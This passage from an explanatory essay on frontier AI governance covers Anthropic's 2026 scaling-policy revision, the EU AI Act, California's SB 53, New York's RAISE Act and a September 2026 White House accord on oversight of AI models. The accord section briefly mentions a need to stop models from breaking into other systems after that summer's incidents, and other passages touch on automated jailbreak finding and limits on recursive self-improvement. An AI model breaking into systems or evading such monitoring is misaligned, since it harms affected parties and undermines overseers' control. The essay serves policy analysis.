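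Later versions of the policy were looser. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin because it thought the science was not mature enough to determine how large the margin should be. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company also widened the exception for rivals, so that it could lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. It would then have to make the case for regulation to the US government.

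Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter measures are in the second group, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Much as in the example of Alder and Birch, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

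In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons:

- Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these tests could not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.
- Governments had acted slowly. Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade them to regulate everyone, but unclear results made a weak case, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness.
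- The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cited a report by the RAND Corporation, which describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

Williams and Freund add another reason. Under the old policy, the company had a motive to conclude that a model had not reached a threshold, because admitting that it had could force a very expensive pause. Dropping the pledge weakens that motive.

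Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new version, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, although it had been easy to think the company was binding itself. One executive told TIME more bluntly that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

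Critics thought people had relied on Anthropic's promise and that Anthropic had let them. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. He asked, "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?" Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. They argued that a company that believes the problem is collective should push harder for regulation, and that Anthropic had done less than its own reasoning called for.

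Even so, Williams and Freund viewed the new version more favourably the longer they studied it. They reasoned that Anthropic could keep the pledge and fall behind, keep it and later use the exception, or drop it openly, and they preferred the last option. They also valued the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must assess its overall risk every three to six months and explain why it went ahead, including for some models it uses only internally.

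Both sides have a point, but Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023 as in 2026. The footnote in its first policy shows that the company had foreseen careless rivals and decided that they were no excuse. The change was mostly that Anthropic had come closer to having to bear the consequences of a pause. This is good evidence that a voluntary pledge is weakest when a company is about to have to act on it, even if the company's leaders take the danger seriously.

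Anthropic retained some promises to delay. It will hold back a model that could do the work of a large, first-rate research team if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one has good safeguards and that its own are worse. But it has not promised to delay in a close race with at least one careless rival, which is the case that worries most people. In April 2026 it added a sentence saying that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Alder, in the example, is also free to pause but loses money if it does.

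Anthropic also sets public safety goals, which it calls ambitious but not binding, and grades itself on them. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it reached this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run since April. This result is specific and useful, but Anthropic chose the goal, made the comparison and decided that it had succeeded.

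### What the laws added

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 made part of the White House list compulsory. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the security of the weights and the results of red-teaming, but they did not need permission to continue. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, and did not need Congress's approval to do so.

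The European Union's AI Act is harder to undo. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, protect them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The July 2025 code of practice describes one way to meet these duties. Companies may refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, but the Act still applies to them.

California passed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. Legislators elsewhere have worked on similar rules, including SB 315 in Illinois. The table compares the federal order, the EU rules and the two state laws.

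| | US executive order, 2023 | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | None; companies reported to the government | Full reports go to the EU's AI Office; summaries for the public where needed | Safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Safety framework and model reports |
| Incident reporting | None | Within 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
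| Protection for whistleblowers | None | Yes, through the EU's general law | Yes, with an anonymous channel at large developers | None in the act itself |
| Outside audit | None | Outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions | Not required | Not required |
| Largest fine | None of its own | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
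| December 2026 | Revoked | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The New York date comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Unlike the lists, these laws set penalties and name an authority to receive reports. In California, companies report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can sue them. Companies can also be fined for false statements about catastrophic risk, which makes it riskier to publish a flattering framework and ignore it. Whistleblower protections help with the monitoring problem because employees can see training records that journalists and researchers cannot. Anthropic's policy also protects staff who report violations, but a company can change its own policy, unlike the law.

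The fines vary greatly in how much they would deter. Alder gains $20 million by rushing, so a $1 million fine would not change its decision. The EU's 3% fine could reach $300 million for a company with $10 billion in turnover, which would easily change that decision. The state laws rely more on publicity, lawsuits and companies' wish to avoid further regulation than on the size of the fine.

The laws do much less about thresholds. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it sets its thresholds and to follow its framework, but lets the developer choose the levels. The developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and did not prevent the change. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so its scaling policy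 remains voluntary.

The EU goes further. Companies still propose their own limits, but the European Commission can examine them and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market. In the example, the Commission could use this power to make both Alder and Birch delay. It can keep a model from European customers, but it cannot stop a company abroad from training one.

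### Tested wording or lost time

One can see the lists as trial runs for these laws. On this view, governments did not know enough in 2023 to write good rules, and voluntary promises let them find out which practices companies could follow. Williams and Freund write that company safety frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU rules. Anthropic claims more modestly that the principles behind such frameworks "helped to inform" early policy. Anthropic has an interest in this being true, but the wording of SB 53 supports the claim fairly well, since it follows the Seoul commitments closely on several subjects.

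| Subject | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main document | Publish a framework for severe risks | Publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it |
| Thresholds | The company sets them and explains how | The company sets them and explains how |
| Model weights | Protect unreleased weights | Describe how it secures unreleased weights |
| Outsiders | Explain "how, if at all", they take part | State the extent to which outside evaluators took part |
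| Changes | Disclose them, with reasons | Publish them within 30 days, with reasons |
| Secrets | Withhold details that would increase risk or reveal too much commercially | Withhold trade secrets and details that would endanger security |

Some of these matches are weak evidence of borrowing. Any drafter would limit the security rule to unreleased weights, because released weights no longer need guarding. The line on outsiders is stronger evidence. Under both texts, companies are to report how far outsiders were involved, though a drafter starting afresh could simply have required outside involvement. California's legislators may have taken the idea from the companies' frameworks rather than directly from Seoul, but those frameworks were largely a product of the Seoul promise. The borrowing between the states is clearer, since New York amended its act to bring it close to California's.

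The same evidence also supports a less flattering view, that the lists delayed legislation and let companies write the standard. If legislators copy only what companies have already agreed to, they leave out whatever companies refused. The companies in Seoul would not promise an outside check, and SB 53 does not require one. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, four months after the Seoul summit.

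The claim that the commitments delayed legislation is weaker. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, before any of the lists, and Biden signed his executive order three months after the first companies signed the White House commitments. Frontier AI legislation faced many other obstacles in Congress, including the change of government and fear of falling behind China. Nobody has shown that a federal law would have passed in 2023 or 2024 if the companies had promised nothing.

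The companies' influence on the content is much easier to see. The lists probably made the first laws quicker to write and easier to pass, but left the most important decision, how much danger is acceptable, mostly to the companies. A legislator who could get only a modest law through might reasonably have accepted that trade-off. But it means that a company complying with SB 53 has followed its own rules, which may be lax.

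### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed another voluntary text, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Four of the seven companies that agreed to the first White House list in July 2023 signed again. Of the other three, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended without signing, and Inflection did not sign.

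The accord is one page long and sets out four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and so does an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both and makes sure the problems they find get fixed.

In July 2023 the White House mostly listed practices, such as red-teaming and watermarking, without specifying who would check that companies followed them. The accord contains fewer practices and more supervision, including the outside check on a company's controls that critics had said was lacking in 2023. It also adds alignment and the need to stop models from breaking into other systems, which is unsurprising after that summer's incidents.

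The supervision also has gaps. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. Unless the signatories agree on standards at the regular meetings they have promised to hold, one company could hire a demanding auditor and another a lenient one, and both would comply. The four layers include neither a public report, which was one of the more useful items in 2023, nor a threshold at which a company must stop.

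Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. In 2023, the Biden administration wrote that new laws would be necessary, whereas the accord only leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law over time.

Anthropic has since taken the most visible steps. Its chief executive reported in November that outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's had begun work at the company (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic had committed to this before it signed the accord, so little of this can be credited to the accord. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after the signing, and the accord did not require an auditor to approve the release.

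On 30 November, Anthropic also announced a delay of at least six weeks for its next model, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said the company may extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Reports differ on what Anthropic is delaying. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that it had pushed back training, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. A company that delays only the release still has the model and can use it internally.

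Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Nolan reported that rumours had spread the weekend before that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company did not confirm the rumours, and some experts doubted them. Outsiders must take Anthropic's account on trust, much as they did when it reviewed its own policy in 2024.

The delay is some evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the two-company example. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month, and its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have thought that caution was good for the company, or that a six-week delay would do it little harm. One morning's trading is weak evidence of either, and investors might have reacted very differently to a year-long pause.

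Anthropic was already facing criticism when it made the announcement. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters to call for a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors.

Amodei now wants a law, and has proposed independent testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, risk assessments that cover internal training runs, limits on recursive self-improvement, and slower frontier development. Most of these measures would bind every company at once, which is what Alder and Birch need, though the resulting standard would again have started as a company's draft.

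One of Amodei's proposals shows roughly how much the missing rule matters to Anthropic. He suggested that companies should have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. In the meantime, Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own.
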